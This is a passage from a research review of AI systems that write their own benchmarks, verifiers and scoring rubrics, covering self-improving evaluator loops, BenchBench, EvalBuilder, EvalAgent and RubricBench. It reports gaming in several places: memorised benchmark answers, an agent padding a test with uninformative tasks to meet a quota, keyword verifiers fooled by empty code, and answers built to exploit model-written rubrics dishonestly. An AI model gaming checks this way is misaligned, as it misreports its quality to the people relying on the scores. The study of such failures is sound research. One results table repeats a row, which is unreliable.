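A reviewer that rejects everything scores ½, and so does one that accepts everything. To do better, a reviewer has to distinguish between papers.

The search chose a reviewer that accepted 32% of the human papers and 29–31% of the AI-written ones. Its accuracy on the human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for HGM-H's. The meta-agent had instructed it to require a clear contribution and claims supported by evidence, and not to be swayed by fluent writing. The meta-agent wrote this wording early in the search, but the version containing it was chosen only after the objective changed.

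Iacob and colleagues say that this reviewer found "a human-versus-machine line the benchmark never drew". The anchor did not draw that line, but people directed the system to it. They knew that AI reviewers were lenient towards AI-written papers and decided to count every acceptance of such a paper as a mistake. Nobody checked whether the individual papers deserved to be rejected, so the new objective relies on an assumption about AI-written papers as a class, whereas the anchor records decisions about actual papers. If the AI writer had become better than the average human author, a reviewer that accepted both at the same rate would be wrong.

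Iacob and colleagues accept that the anchor limits their system. The evaluators can drift if the anchor is noisy or biased, and even a good anchor, which keeps them accurate, stops them from going beyond the judgements it contains. Iacob and colleagues propose to keep the anchor as a safeguard and add other objectives to direct the search. Someone has to choose those objectives, and in the experiments so far people have chosen them.

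### Models that train on their own tasks

The Red Queen system edits the code and instructions around a language model but leaves the model unchanged. In other projects, a model writes tasks and ways to check the answers, then trains on the tasks.

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, did this for agents that use software tools, such as a shop's order system. A model first explores the tools and then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three answers that should fail. The system runs the code and keeps the task only if the checking program accepts the solution and rejects the three answers that should fail. A copy of the model then attempts the tasks and learns from its successes.

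This method raised the average success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 12.0% to 23.5% on existing benchmarks. An earlier self-improvement method reached only 12.9%. With the new method, success rose from 16.2% to 44.9% in web browsing but only from 2.5% to 4.2% in airline bookings. The model that wrote the tasks stayed the same throughout, so the tests didn't improve along with the agent.

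In *SPICE* (2025), as in AutoBencher, the question writer works from outside sources instead of from memory. One role, the Challenger, writes questions based on a large collection of documents, and another, the Reasoner, tries to answer them. Training this way produced better results in mathematics and general reasoning than similar training without documents.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, let the model write whole environments, such as puzzle games that take several moves to solve. Each is a program that contains the rules, the scoring and the check on the final answer. The same model then plays the games, with and without a hint that it has also written. Let r̄(hint) and r̄(no hint) be its average scores in the two cases. The designer's reward depends partly on

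r̄(hint) − r̄(no hint).

This is close to zero for a game that the model always wins or can't win even with help. It is large when the model can nearly solve the game, which is where it has most to learn. The rest of the reward favours games that the model wins about half the time.

A model with 30 billion parameters raised its average score from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning, none of which it had trained on. The best alternative with a fixed set of environments reached 53.0. The designer also learned to write less obvious games, and the share of its physics games that revealed the relevant formula at the start fell from a quarter early in training to 5% by the end.

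Liu and colleagues gave the designer a fresh selection of mathematical and scientific documents each time it wrote new games. Without the documents, 100 games were by one measure equivalent in variety to only 4 different ones, compared with 68 in the full system, and at one stage the model wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Its benchmark average peaked at 53.5 about a quarter of the way through training and then declined.

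The documents alone weren't enough, though. In another version, the designer had them but didn't learn from its results or remember earlier games. Its games were just as varied as the full system's, but the model's best average was 40.5, well below its starting score.

Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, use the difference between two models' scores to decide which questions to keep. An AI agent reads a computer science paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric. A weak model and a strong model then answer the question. The agent keeps the question only if the strong model scores at least 65%, the weak one scores below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise, it writes another.

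Ordinary prompting had produced questions on which the two models scored almost the same, 67.7% and 69.6%. The agent needed an average of 6.6 attempts per accepted question, but the models' scores on those questions were much further apart, at 45.8% and 77.2%. Training the weak model on the accepted questions raised its score on similar new ones from 36.6% to 63.2%, while training it on the ordinary questions raised its score only to 50.0%. But Kimi-K2.6, the model that wrote the questions and rubrics, also graded the final test, so the weak model may have learned some of what Kimi-K2.6 tends to score highly as well as computer science.

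The fixed thresholds worked poorly for questions about law because ordinary prompting already produced questions that were too hard for the weak model. Kulikov and colleagues dropped the thresholds and had a model decide which questions to accept by judging whether each was suitable for training, although people had told it what the questions were for.

The table shows what stayed outside the model's control in each project.

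| Project | What the model wrote | What was fixed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Challenging agents (Zhou and colleagues) | Tasks, checking programs, example solutions and failures | The tools and their data, code execution, the final tests |
| *SPICE* | Questions | The document collection, the final tests |
| SPADE (Liu and colleagues) | Games, scoring code and hints | The documents, checks that the code runs, the reward formula and learning method, the final tests |
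| Autodata (Kulikov and colleagues) | Questions, reference answers and rubrics | The papers and legal documents, the two solvers, the judge model, and the thresholds in computer science |

These fixed parts serve different purposes. SPADE's documents supply ideas for new games, but they aren't an anchor, because the system never compares the model's scoring code with an outside standard. A game that ran smoothly but rewarded wrong answers could still enter the training set. The Red Queen anchor checks the evaluators' judgement but supplies no ideas for new kinds of test. A system that invents its own tests may therefore need both an outside source of ideas and an outside check.

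Models also still struggle to produce one good task at a time. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 45 minutes to turn an existing task into a new one that would be useful for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model had to solve the new task one to four times in six attempts. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks failed this requirement, and the best agent's overall score was 18.4 out of 100.

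DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the five agents, so it was writing tasks for itself. It got the difficulty right more often than the others but had the lowest overall score, 9.7. Seven of its 12 tasks at the right difficulty had disqualifying defects. Luo and colleagues explain that the easiest way to match the original's difficulty is to stay close to the original, and their rules exclude near-copies. This resembles the repeated mazes in SPADE, though the evidence comes from only one model.

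### Who confirms the improvement

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, most of them from 2026, and classified each by what the system improves and who confirms the improvement. In the first arrangement for confirming improvements, a person reviews every change. In the second, a test or a model scores the changes automatically, while people check the outcomes and decide what to release. In the third, which they call a closed loop, the system approves and applies its own changes without human review.

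Nearly all the papers belong to the second group. Although 318 papers are about improving evaluators, closed loops are rare in every category. Chen and colleagues searched for papers with selected queries and sorted them mostly by automatic rules, so the exact counts matter less than the overall pattern. They also couldn't see unpublished work inside AI companies, which may be further ahead.

Their classification takes the goal as given. It records who checks a result against the current criterion, but not whether anyone asks if that criterion is still right. A company could review every change to its bug-finding system without ever considering whether to measure something else.

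In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of 45 recent systems relied on checks a machine could run easily, such as a test suite or an answer key. Of the 55 self-improvement loops they counted across 22 fields, all but two were in fields where a program, a simulation or a repeat of a published result could check the work. The exceptions were in robotics and in one narrow legal task.

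Loops seem to be rare in law and history more because results are hard to check than because models are worse at those subjects. Tan and colleagues compared 17 fields and found that those with easier checks had more loops, even after allowing for how much the models knew. Knowledge had a weaker relationship with the number of loops once they allowed for the type of check. Researchers may prefer fields where experiments are cheap, but the availability of a check would still be the main constraint.

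Tan and colleagues' own system, MetaRSI-v1, can change its training data, its model, the software around the model, and the order in which it makes these changes. It can't change the evaluator that scores the results. This removes the ambiguity in the example of the 400 pull requests, where catching more bugs and deleting the hard cases led to the same score. MetaRSI-v1 can't raise its score by redefining success, though it may still find ways to exploit flaws in the test. The fixed evaluator also means that MetaRSI-v1 can't correct a bad test.

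### Whether a loop can do without an anchor

Chen and colleagues summarize research on models that revise their own answers as "no external signal, no reliable improvement". Models that reconsider their reasoning without new information often fail to correct it and sometimes make it worse. Most recent systems therefore run code, look up information or use another outside check.

Some methods nevertheless improve a model without giving it correct answers. Chen and colleagues describe one called Self-Verified Distillation, which starts with only questions. The model writes several solutions to each question, checks them and trains on those it judges correct. This improves its performance in mathematics, science and programming. Another method, LaTRO, uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to text to train that model to reason. One interpretation is that such training brings out abilities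 the model already had.

These methods are exceptions to the idea that training always needs an outside judge, but neither revises its standard during training. Self-Verified Distillation has the model check its work in the same way throughout, and LaTRO keeps the same mathematical objective. They show that a model can improve for a while by its own judgement, but not whether it could also keep improving that judgement.

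SPADE without documents comes closer, because its designer kept learning to write new scoring code. It improved on the untrained model at first but didn't keep the gains, and people had still fixed the reward formula and the checks that the code ran. None of these projects shows a system that revised its own standard with nothing fixed outside it and kept its gains.

An anchor doesn't guarantee lasting gains either, because the learning process can fail even when the test is sound. Chen and colleagues cite a study of models learning to program, in which the reward depended on a genuine automatic check. The success rate rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero.

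Iacob and colleagues also haven't shown that the anchor is necessary. In their experiments, they turned off evaluator replacement, the collection of AI-written papers and the deletion of old scores, but they never let a new evaluator take over without checking it against the anchor. They do cite another project, *Who Grades the Grader?*, in which ground truth kept a changing metric reliable.

A direct test would be to run the Red Queen system twice. In one run, a challenger would have to beat the current reviewer on the human decisions to replace it, as it does now. In the other, a challenger would replace the current reviewer if most of the other AI reviewers agreed with the challenger. Researchers would then test the final reviewers from both runs on human decisions that neither had seen. If the reviewer from the second run did as well as the one from the first, the system would not need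 an outside standard to improve, though researchers would still need one to demonstrate the improvement.

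## Whether machine-made benchmarks are valid and informative

Most of the teams that built these systems judged the results by their own measures, which makes the systems hard to compare. Other researchers have compared machine-made tests with human-made ones, or had several models write tests on the same subject. They wanted to know whether the tests were valid and whether they were informative, meaning that they separated stronger systems from weaker ones.

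### Why it is hard to grade a benchmark's author

The obvious way to validate a machine-made benchmark is to check whether it ranks systems in the same order as a trusted human-made one. BenchMaker passed this check against MMLU-Pro. But if the human-made benchmark is faulty, a good machine-made benchmark should produce a different ranking.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from real software projects, shows that a widely used reference benchmark can be unreliable. Besides the faulty tests described earlier, OpenAI found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the original fix for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it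 remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model's rank therefore depends partly on what it saw in training, and a new benchmark without leaked answers might correctly rank the models differently.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to quality. OpenAI audited tasks that systems often failed and found that more than half were defective. Keeping the items that systems fail therefore tends to favor broken ones. Suppose a model writes 100 bug-finding items, of which five are broken, so no AI reviewer can pass them, and another five are sound but too hard for any current reviewer. If the new test includes only the items that every reviewer fails, half of them will be broken, compared with 5% of the original set.

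A machine-made test can also be sound but too easy. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, write new versions of two reading tests. One, CondaQA, tests whether a model understands negation. In one of its passages, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions, but his guitar and car survive, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar. A second version moves the guitar to the list of things destroyed. A model that understands the passage should get both versions right, while one that guesses from familiar phrases will probably miss one. The other, DROP, uses similar pairs to test reasoning about quantities.

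GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the instructions that human question-writers had received, so Gill and colleagues wrote new ones. They had the model produce eight questions for each passage and keep the first that passed a series of checks. In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions followed the original guidelines.

They then asked language researchers to compare the model's edited passages with ones edited by people. The researchers generally preferred the model's because these followed the guidelines more closely. But when Gill and colleagues tested a range of models on both kinds, the human edits were harder and produced a different ranking. They suggest that the model's edits followed the guidelines so well because they were simple. If so, the simplicity that helped these edits win the researchers' approval also made the test less informative, and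 a benchmark may be weak even if experts approve every item.

This was an older model writing without feedback from solvers. AutoSciBench used newer models with that feedback and produced harder tests than the human-made ones, so a model writing a benchmark may need feedback from other models' attempts at its items.

### Comparing models as authors

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared models as benchmark writers by giving them all the same assignment. They started with four human-made benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want). From each they extracted a "domain card" summarizing its topics, typical terms and requirements for language and images. Each model received the card with a few sample items and quotas, such as how many questions to write on each topic and at each of five difficulty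 levels.

Six models wrote questions for all nine variants of the assignment, some in Chinese and some with images, and two more wrote questions for one variant. Together they produced 16,669 questions. A panel of ten models (twelve in that variant) answered them, while automatic checks and a model acting as quality judge removed questions that broke the format rules, were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. About 14,900 questions remained. A model's broken rate is the share of the questions it wrote that failed these checks.

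To calculate an item's discrimination, Zheng and colleagues correlated success on that item with the panel's scores on the rest of the test. For example, five AI code reviewers might score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the other items. If only the best two catch the bug in a new pull request, the item's discrimination is 0.87. If only the worst reviewer catches it, the figure is −0.71, which often means that the answer key is wrong. The table gives the results for the six main authors.

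| Author | Broken items | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Authors with more broken items tended to write less informative tests, even after the checks had removed the items they caught (the correlation between the two columns is −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests only look hard because they are ambiguous or wrong. This is sensible, since a careless author probably also leaves mistakes that the checks miss, and a wrong answer key penalises models that know the right answer.

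The correlation is weak evidence because it is based on six points. Six pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong nearly one time in five. Much of the correlation also comes from GPT-5 mini, which was best on both measures. Among the other five authors, it is −0.15.

Zheng and colleagues also combined discrimination, the broken rate and the share of items with negative discrimination into an index of design quality. The index had a rank correlation of 0.37 with how well the same models answered questions. The researchers infer that writing a good test is partly a separate skill from doing well on one. The AutoSciBench results are consistent with this. Of the two models that wrote its tests, the one that was weaker at solving problems wrote the harder tests.

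But this comparison could include at most eight models, and most were small or old by 2026 standards. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, are the cheaper versions of models released in 2025. When all the models in a study are of similar strength, the link between two abilities looks weaker than it would over a wider range, just as height seems to matter less in basketball if one watches only professionals. Including the strongest current models might reveal a closer link.

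Test-writing may not be a single skill. Qwen3-Next had the lowest discrimination overall, but the highest of the six models in Chinese-language computer science, at 0.434. Among Llama 4 Maverick's computer science questions, 6.4% of those in English were broken, compared with 23.9% of those in Chinese. A company choosing a model to write its tests would learn more from trying the models on its own subject than from the overall ranking.

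The surviving questions were also rather easy. The panel answered 81% to 86% of them correctly on average, depending on the questions' author, which leaves limited room to measure better models.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model that writes a benchmark favours models from its own company. In English-language computer science, most model families did slightly better on questions written by their own family, but Claude did 9.1 percentage points worse on questions written by Claude. This might only mean that Claude wrote harder questions, although other companies' models also differed in how well they did on them.

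All these figures depend on automatic checks finding the broken items, so two people inspected a sample of 150 questions. Of the 146 that both people rated, five had a fatal flaw according to at least one of them, and only one of the five was flagged by both. They gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the questions, largely because they approved almost all of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.32 for fatal flaws and 0.02 for whether the answer key was correct.

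The low number of flaws is encouraging, but the audit can't confirm that the broken rates are accurate. For instance, neither person found a fatal flaw in any of the 22 questions from Doubao, although the automatic checks had rejected an eighth of its work. Some of those rejections may have been for formatting errors, which a reader is less likely to count as fatal. Automatic checks can also miss flaws. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, software engineers marked 9.4% of the benchmark as having tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while the review led by AI agents marked only 4.1%.

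### Building a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark

Most of the questions in BenchBench were multiple choice, which left little to decide about how to score the answers. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the harder job of writing both the tasks and the verifier. The aim was a short test that would rank agents in the same order as a full evaluation, because running an agent on a long engineering task can take hours and a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

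Five agents each had up to 16 hours to build a substitute for SWE-bench Verified, and up to 16 more to build one for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The target was about 50 new tasks. Each agent could see how seven "visible" models had scored on the original benchmark and read records of their attempts. It could also run those models on its draft tasks, check whether their scores fell in the same order as on the original, and revise. Three held-out models, which the agent could not use while building the test, took it after the agent submitted it.

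Zhu and colleagues mainly use pairwise accuracy to judge the result:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order) / (pairs that the original benchmark ranks).

Suppose the company's full test gives four AI reviewers, A, B, C and D, scores of 80, 70, 60 and 50, and a quick substitute gives them 75, 78, 55 and 55. The substitute orders four of the six pairs correctly. It wrongly puts B above A, and its tie between C and D also counts as wrong. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67, while random guessing would average 0.5.

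The best substitute for SWE-bench Verified came from GPT-5.4, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.619. The best one for Terminal-Bench came from Claude Opus 4.7, with an accuracy of 0.689. Five of the ten submissions scored below 0.5.

With only ten models to rank, even the best scores could be luck. Claude's score of 0.689 means it put 31 of 45 pairs in the right order. A random ranking of ten models does at least that well about 8% of the time, and the best of five random rankings does so about a third of the time. GPT-5.4 got 26 of 42 pairs right, while random guessing would get 21 on average.

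The worst failure was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench. Its accuracy was 0.700 on pairs of visible models but 0.136 (3 of 22) on pairs that included a held-out model. The test seems to have fitted the models the agent could study but not the others. The drop is less surprising than it looks because the 22 pairs aren't independent. If three held-out models belong at the top of a ranking and a test places them at the bottom, every comparison between them and the visible models will be wrong.

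In five of the ten runs, accuracy was higher on pairs that included a held-out model, so the results as a whole don't show a general failure with unfamiliar models. Accuracy fell more consistently on fresh answers from the same visible models, which Zhu and colleagues collected after each submission. The table shows three runs whose histories they describe.

| Agent and original benchmark | Visible pairs, during construction | Visible pairs, fresh answers | Pairs with a held-out model |
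|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 0.905 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's benchmark is an example of how such a gap can arise. The model wrote a large pool of tasks and searched for a subset that put the visible models in the right order. Nine tasks did this well, but the rules required at least 40, so it added 31 on which every visible model got the same score. The 40-task benchmark therefore gave no more information than the nine tasks alone. Because so few tasks decided the order, slight changes in the models' answers were enough to change it.

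Two of the better results also need a caveat about the three held-out models. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of them, so part of its score on unfamiliar models comes from its own answers to a test it wrote. In a GPT-5.4 run on SWE-bench, the held-out model Kimi K2.6 had been answering during construction under the name of an older version because of a mix-up.

SWE-bench Verified has faults of its own, so low agreement with it doesn't prove that a substitute is bad. But Zhu and colleagues also read the agents' verifiers and found errors that would be errors under any standard. One of GPT-5.4's verifiers gave marks for keywords and for signs of code and testing. When the researchers gave it answers made up of the expected keywords, an empty function and some padding, those answers scored highly. GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench verifier had scoring rules for only six kinds of answer. One task outside those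 six asked for a function to merge overlapping intervals, and every answer to it that wasn't blank scored 0.1, right or wrong. The task was reasonable and the agent had written a reference answer, but the score didn't depend on either.

Some of the agents' work was what a competent human designer would do. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that every visible model got full marks on 42 of its first 50 tasks, and rewrote tasks to include awkward cases. It also found mistakes in its own answer key, including expected outputs that were wrong because a common data format changes one type of list into another. GLM-5.2 noticed that its programmatic tests covered only 30 of its 50 tasks, so it combined them with a model's judgement and some checks on the structure of the code, and tried seven ways of weighting the three. The agents could find faults in a test, but they usually judged their fixes by the same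 few scores they had been fitting.

### Writing an evaluation for one agent

Companies often want to know how well a single agent works, and then there is no ranking to reproduce. Zhou, Woo and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs studied this situation in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026). They collected 20 agents, including a trip planner and a program that processes medical documents, and had AI systems write an evaluation for each. The systems usually had the agent's code and records of what it had done. In half of the 40 cases, the request named something to measure, such as whether the agent extracted medical terms correctly, and in the rest it only asked for an evaluation.

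Zhou and colleagues counted an evaluation as successful if it ran the first time and produced meaningful results. A program that gives every agent zero, for example, would not count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 17.5% of cases when it had to write the whole evaluation in response to a single prompt, and in 35% when it was part of a coding assistant that could run and correct its own code. The assistant succeeded in 30% of cases when asked to plan first, so planning didn't help.

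The plans tended to be too ambitious. The assistant that planned first wrote an average of 12 metrics and about 1,900 lines of code per agent, and the code often didn't do what the plan specified. In one case the plan called for an expert to rate answers from 1 to 5, but the program only looked for keywords. The program that evaluated the trip planner searched itineraries for a list of action verbs, so a sentence saying that a museum was closed could score as well as a detailed plan for visiting it.

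The researchers then gave the assistant "evaluation skills", which are instructions for designing an evaluation, with templates, reusable code and access to current documentation for the software it needed. This system, EvalAgent, succeeded in 65% of cases with an average of 289 lines of code. Three experts compared its evaluations with those of the assistant that planned first, and they preferred EvalAgent's 79.5% of the time.

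The improvement from 17.5% to 65% overstates what the skills contributed. An assistant that saw only the agent's source code, with no skills and no records of its behaviour, succeeded in 24 of 40 cases (60%), two fewer than EvalAgent. Some of the assistant's evaluations ran on simple stand-ins instead of the agent's real behaviour, which made success easier and less useful. Without the up-to-date documentation, EvalAgent's success rate fell to 20%, so much of the difficulty was in getting the software to run. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from one default setting, and fixing it would raise the success rate from 65% to an estimated 87.5%.

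A program that runs and gives varied scores may still give the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues had no correct evaluations to compare with, so they asked experts which of two evaluations they preferred. The experts agreed with one another almost perfectly. This makes it fairly certain that EvalAgent's evaluations were better than the alternative, but preferring one evaluation to another doesn't show that either measures the agent's quality accurately.

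### Items, verifiers and new standards

The models in these studies were better at writing questions than at writing the programs that score the answers. Most of BenchBench's questions passed its checks, but some of EvalBuilder's verifiers ignored what the answer said, even though the tasks were reasonable. Kalelioğlu reports in *Agentic IT* that, in a September 2026 test by the consultancy AIMultiple, none of 32 benchmarks written by 16 models came with proof that its scorer gave blank answers zero and correct answers full marks.

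Ordinary engineering can reduce this weakness. An author can run a blank answer, a correct answer and a plausible wrong one through every verifier, and discard any task on which the three don't get suitably different scores. The system behind the self-challenging agents described earlier already screened tasks in much this way. EvalBuilder did not require its agents to do this. Its submission checks covered the number of tasks and whether the verifier ran, but not whether each task had a working scoring rule.

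None of these studies could have detected a model creating a new standard, because each one measured success against a standard that people had supplied. EvalBuilder would even penalise such a model. In the earlier example, the company's first benchmark rewarded AI reviewers for comments that resembled human ones. Reviewer A imitates complaints about variable names and scores 70, while reviewer B finds real bugs and scores 50. An agent that copied this standard would rank A above B and get a pairwise accuracy of 1, while one that noticed the fault and wrote a test of bug-finding would rank B first and get 0. EvalBuilder works this way by design, because an inexpensive substitute is meant to give the same answer as the original.

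For an item to get a high discrimination score in BenchBench, its results must agree with the rest of the test, but they need not agree with a human ranking. If 49 items measure bug-finding and one measures how clearly a reviewer explains a bug to a junior programmer, that one item may have low or negative discrimination even though it is valid. The measure favours tests in which every item captures the same ability, and in BenchBench the domain card had largely determined that ability.

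EvalAgent came closer to creating its own criteria when the request didn't say what to measure, because it then had to choose the metrics itself. It succeeded about as often in these cases as in others. However, people had written its instructions for choosing metrics, and the experts judged relevance by their own ideas of what matters in an agent. A metric that was valuable for a reason the experts hadn't thought of would probably have lost the comparison.

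To find out whether a model can improve on an existing standard, researchers would need evidence from outside both the old test and the new one. For example, a company with a benchmark for AI code reviewers could have a model redesign it, use both versions to rank several reviewers, and then put the reviewers to work on similar projects for six months. If the new ranking better predicted how many bugs reached customers, the model would have found a better way to measure bug-finding. The experiment would not test whether bugs reaching customers are what the company should care about.

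## Whether models can write good scoring criteria

No program can check whether a review comment explains a bug clearly, so a company that cares about clarity needs a rubric that a person or a model can apply. Developers now often have a model write the rubric too. They use such rubrics to train models as well as to compare them, so a bad criterion can teach a model to give bad answers.

### From a request to a score

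A developer usually gives the model a user's request and asks what a good answer must do. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one prompt to tell the model to look for stated and implied requirements, matters of style and things to avoid. The model then writes a checklist that separates essential criteria from optional ones. It doesn't see any answers while it does this.

A judge, which is usually also a model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, combine these decisions with the formula

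score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / W₊,

where vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the number of points for that criterion, and W₊ is the total of the positive points. A result below zero counts as zero. Suppose the company gives a review 5 points for naming the faulty function, 3 for explaining the failure and 2 for suggesting a fix that works, and takes away 4 for a false alarm. A review that names the function and explains the failure but also raises a false alarm scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 0.4.

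In RubricBench, the judge marks two answers to the same request against a checklist (the rubric) and then names the better one.

### Two rubrics for an impossible request

One user in RubricBench asked for Java code to convert queries from SQL, the standard language for table-based databases, into queries for MongoDB, which stores data differently. The user wanted it to handle "all the cases", which the human annotators considered unrealistic. The table compares the annotators' rubric with a model's.

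| | Human rubric | Model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Handling all cases | The answer must admit that this is unrealistic | The answer must do it |
| Scope | The answer must say which queries it supports and which it excludes | No criterion |
| Code | The code must work for the supported queries | The code must use particular tools, such as the JSqlParser library, and a particular design |
| Preferred answer | Explains the problem and offers a converter for some queries | Converts some queries but claims to handle them all |

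The user hadn't asked for JSqlParser or any particular design. The model's rubric was detailed and looked professional, but it rewarded the misleading answer.

Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric favoured an answer that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total.

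### How large the gap is

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each labeled with the answer people preferred. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that were likely to mislead a careless judge. In many of them, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, was better formatted or sounded more confident. Two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

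The table shows how often seven models picked the answer that people preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Human rubric | Its own rubric | Gap between rubrics (points) | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
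| GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report a "27% accuracy gap", by which they mean percentage points. In relative terms the difference is larger, since the human rubrics raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 47%. (They give the gap for GPT-OSS-120B as 27.3 points, but their own accuracy figures differ by 28.3.)

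Extra computing time didn't narrow the gap. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics for each request instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Repeatedly refining the rubrics also made little difference. Yet Gemini reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per request, and 85.3% with eight.

Most of the gap comes from the criteria themselves, not from how the models apply them. When Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs, the judges were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini.

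Models sometimes misapply good criteria. One request required a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. The model judging the answers noted that both failed this requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five criteria.

### What the models leave out

Zhang and colleagues also matched the criteria one by one. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria. The best of them, CheckEval, starts from general criteria that people wrote.

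Between 54.1% and 76.2% of the generated criteria matched none of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, but that name is too harsh. Most of the human rubrics had four to six criteria, while three of the five methods wrote more than 13 on average. A model's rubric with 15 criteria could include all five from a human rubric and still have a hallucination rate of 67%. Low recall is better evidence of a problem, because a bad answer can then fail an important requirement without losing any points.

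Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are good at checking what a request says but often miss what it implies, such as that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks. The models also paid more attention to surface features than people did. Another model judged that 12.8% of their criteria demanded an exact form or wording, compared with 7.7% of the human criteria. It rated 17.9% of the models' criteria irrelevant, but also 10.1% of the human ones. Both differences are fairly small.

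The results were worst for safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. The human rubrics required a refusal when a request was inappropriate, whereas the models' rubrics tended to check whether the answer had done everything the user asked.

### Newer models

All seven models in the table are now well behind the best available. In June, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026, *Support Vector Rubrics*) reran RubricBench with GPT-5.4, which was right 60.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 61.1% with none. They also tested GPT-OSS-120B on a wider range of answer pairs, which Zhang and colleagues hadn't selected to be misleading. Its accuracy was 78.5% with its own rubrics and 87.0% with none, so a model's own rubrics can make its judgments less accurate.

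*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on requests like the one for the SQL converter. Each of its 169 tasks combines a few documents with a question that the documents can't answer. One question calls for an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but according to the documents, no prevention trials exist. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of success. An answer that exploited this scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

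To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues have one model write a rubric and another write an answer designed to score well on it. They count the rubric as exploited if this answer scores at least as high as an honest one but violates a list of honesty conditions they prepared for the task. On the same 150 tasks, the answers exploited 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5, 10% to 11% of those by three versions of GPT-5.6, 18% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4 mini.

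Newer and larger models therefore seem to be better at this, though the exact rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 was also both the attacker and the model that checked for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, the rate for one set of 45 rubrics rose from 33.3% to 66.7% with one alternative and 75.6% with another. The tasks also differ from RubricBench's, so a low rate on them doesn't show that Opus 5 has closed the gap on RubricBench.

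### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun and colleagues closed nearly all of the gap without asking anyone to write a rubric. They showed GPT-OSS-120B pairs of answers to the same request, told it which one was better, and asked for criteria that would tell them apart. They argue that the usual question, "what makes a good response?", produces criteria such as clarity and completeness, which both answers may meet.

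This produced a bank of about a thousand criteria. For each new request, the system picks the six most relevant and calculates

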